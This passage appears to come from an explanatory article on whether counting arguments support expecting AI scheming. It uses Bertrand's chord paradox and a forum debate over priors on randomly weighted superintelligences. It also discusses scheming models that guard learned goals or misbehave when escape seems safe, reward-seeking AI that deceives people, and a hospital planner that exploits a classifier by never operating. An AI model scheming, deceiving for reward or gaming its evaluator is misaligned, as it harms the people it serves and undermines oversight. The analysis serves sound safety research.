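A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox, a well-known puzzle in probability, to explain this problem. Belrose and Pope had also mentioned the paradox as a case where the principle of indifference contradicts itself. The puzzle starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The task is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

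Let the radius be 1. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), and the triangle's sides have length √3. The chord is longer than a side whenever d is less than ½. There are at least three natural ways to draw it at random:

- **Random endpoints.** Pick two points on the circle and turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lies on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
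- **Random distance.** Pick a radius, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The point has to be in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Random midpoint.** Pick any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. The midpoint has to lie in a circle of radius ½, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

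Each method treats some quantity as equally likely to take any value, and each calculation is correct. The answers differ because the methods give d different distributions. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is produced.

The post's author argued that counting arguments have the same gap. They reduce a complicated future system to one feature, such as its goal, and then spread probability evenly over that feature's possible values. Choosing a different feature would give a different answer, just as changing the map projection changes how large Greenland looks. The author accepted that our ignorance is a reason to be uncertain about AI goals, but denied that it is a reason to be confident they will be bad.

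The paradox shows that indifference alone doesn't fix a probability, but it doesn't show that every probability is equally reasonable. The three answers for the chord differ by at most a factor of two, which is close enough to settle whether long chords are extremely rare. Similarly, if every sensible way of describing AI systems gave good goals a tiny share, the choice of description wouldn't matter much.

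### A superintelligence with random weights

One reader made this reply below the post, arguing that almost any way of setting up the possibilities gives friendly goals a very small share unless someone deliberately builds in specific information that favours them. The author answered that this is itself a counting argument, because saying that "almost any" set-up has some property requires a way of counting set-ups, which raises the original problem again.

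The reader then proposed taking a GPT-2-style transformer with a quadrillion layers and considering every possible setting of its weights at a fixed numerical precision. Some fraction of these settings would presumably be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, and some fraction of those would be friendly. The reader expected the second fraction to be vanishingly small, and had earlier suggested odds of 1 to 10^9999 for a "random neural-net ASI", while making clear that the number was made up.

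This set-up avoids Bertrand's problem because computers store weights with limited precision, which makes the number of settings finite. The author agreed that it was a more reasonable starting point. It still differs from an ordinary draw of random weights, because it discards every setting that doesn't produce a superintelligence, which is practically all of them. It also doesn't require the remaining systems to fit any training data. Most of them might know no human language, while developers train current language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Friendly systems could be a tiny share of all possible superintelligences and still be a large share of those that fit such data.

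The reader's rough guess for a friendly system started at odds of 1 to 10^9999 and rose to about 20% after pretraining on text and perhaps 50% after further training. Going from the starting odds to 20% takes about 33,000 bits of evidence, or 4 kilobytes, and training sets are vastly larger. The size of the starting number therefore matters very little, as with Carlsmith's 2¹⁰⁰. The conclusion depends on whether any of the data distinguish friendly systems from unfriendly ones that would give the same answers.

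The author replied with an example from biology. The author supposed that most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce a shapeless lump of brain without legs. Mice have legs because natural selection favoured them. Some training process might likewise reliably favour AI systems that don't kill people. The example shows that an outcome can be likely even if it makes up a small share of the possibilities. It gives no reason to think that present training methods favour such systems, and the author said only that we don't know how hard it would be to find a method that does.

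They also disagreed about whether such deep uncertainty should be given a probability. The reader proposed a bet, made by someone watching from outside, that pays a billion dollars if ASI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The reader argued that anyone who accepts has an implied probability. That is true, but anyone maximising expected payout would accept if they thought the chance of survival was above 1 in 100 billion, so accepting is compatible with almost any view about AI risk. By the end, the author agreed that counting arguments are some evidence, but gave them less weight the less they resemble how developers train AI systems.

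### Bad goals without a random draw

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments can't support such a low number, because removing a reason to expect something isn't evidence against it. They also need evidence that training works against schemers, and they briefly offer some, including networks' bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input does. They argue that a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But trained language models already respond very differently to instructions that differ by a single "not", so this bias doesn't prevent all such changes.

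An AI can also have bad goals without scheming. Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past its coin because of a flaw in its training levels. Carlsmith notes that an AI whose only goal is reward may deceive people to get it. Belrose and Pope themselves describe an imaginary hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans, the system would find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They use the example to show that strong optimisation needn't lead to scheming, but the patients would still go untreated.

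Carlsmith also gives a reason to worry about scheming that doesn't depend on counting arguments. During training, an AI might learn a long-term goal because the goal leads to good results early on, and only later understand its situation well enough to protect that goal. Whether this happens depends on the tasks, the rewards and the order in which the AI acquires its abilities. The experiments he suggests therefore use trained models. They include tests of whether a model misbehaves when it seems to have a safe opportunity, and interpretability research on its goals.
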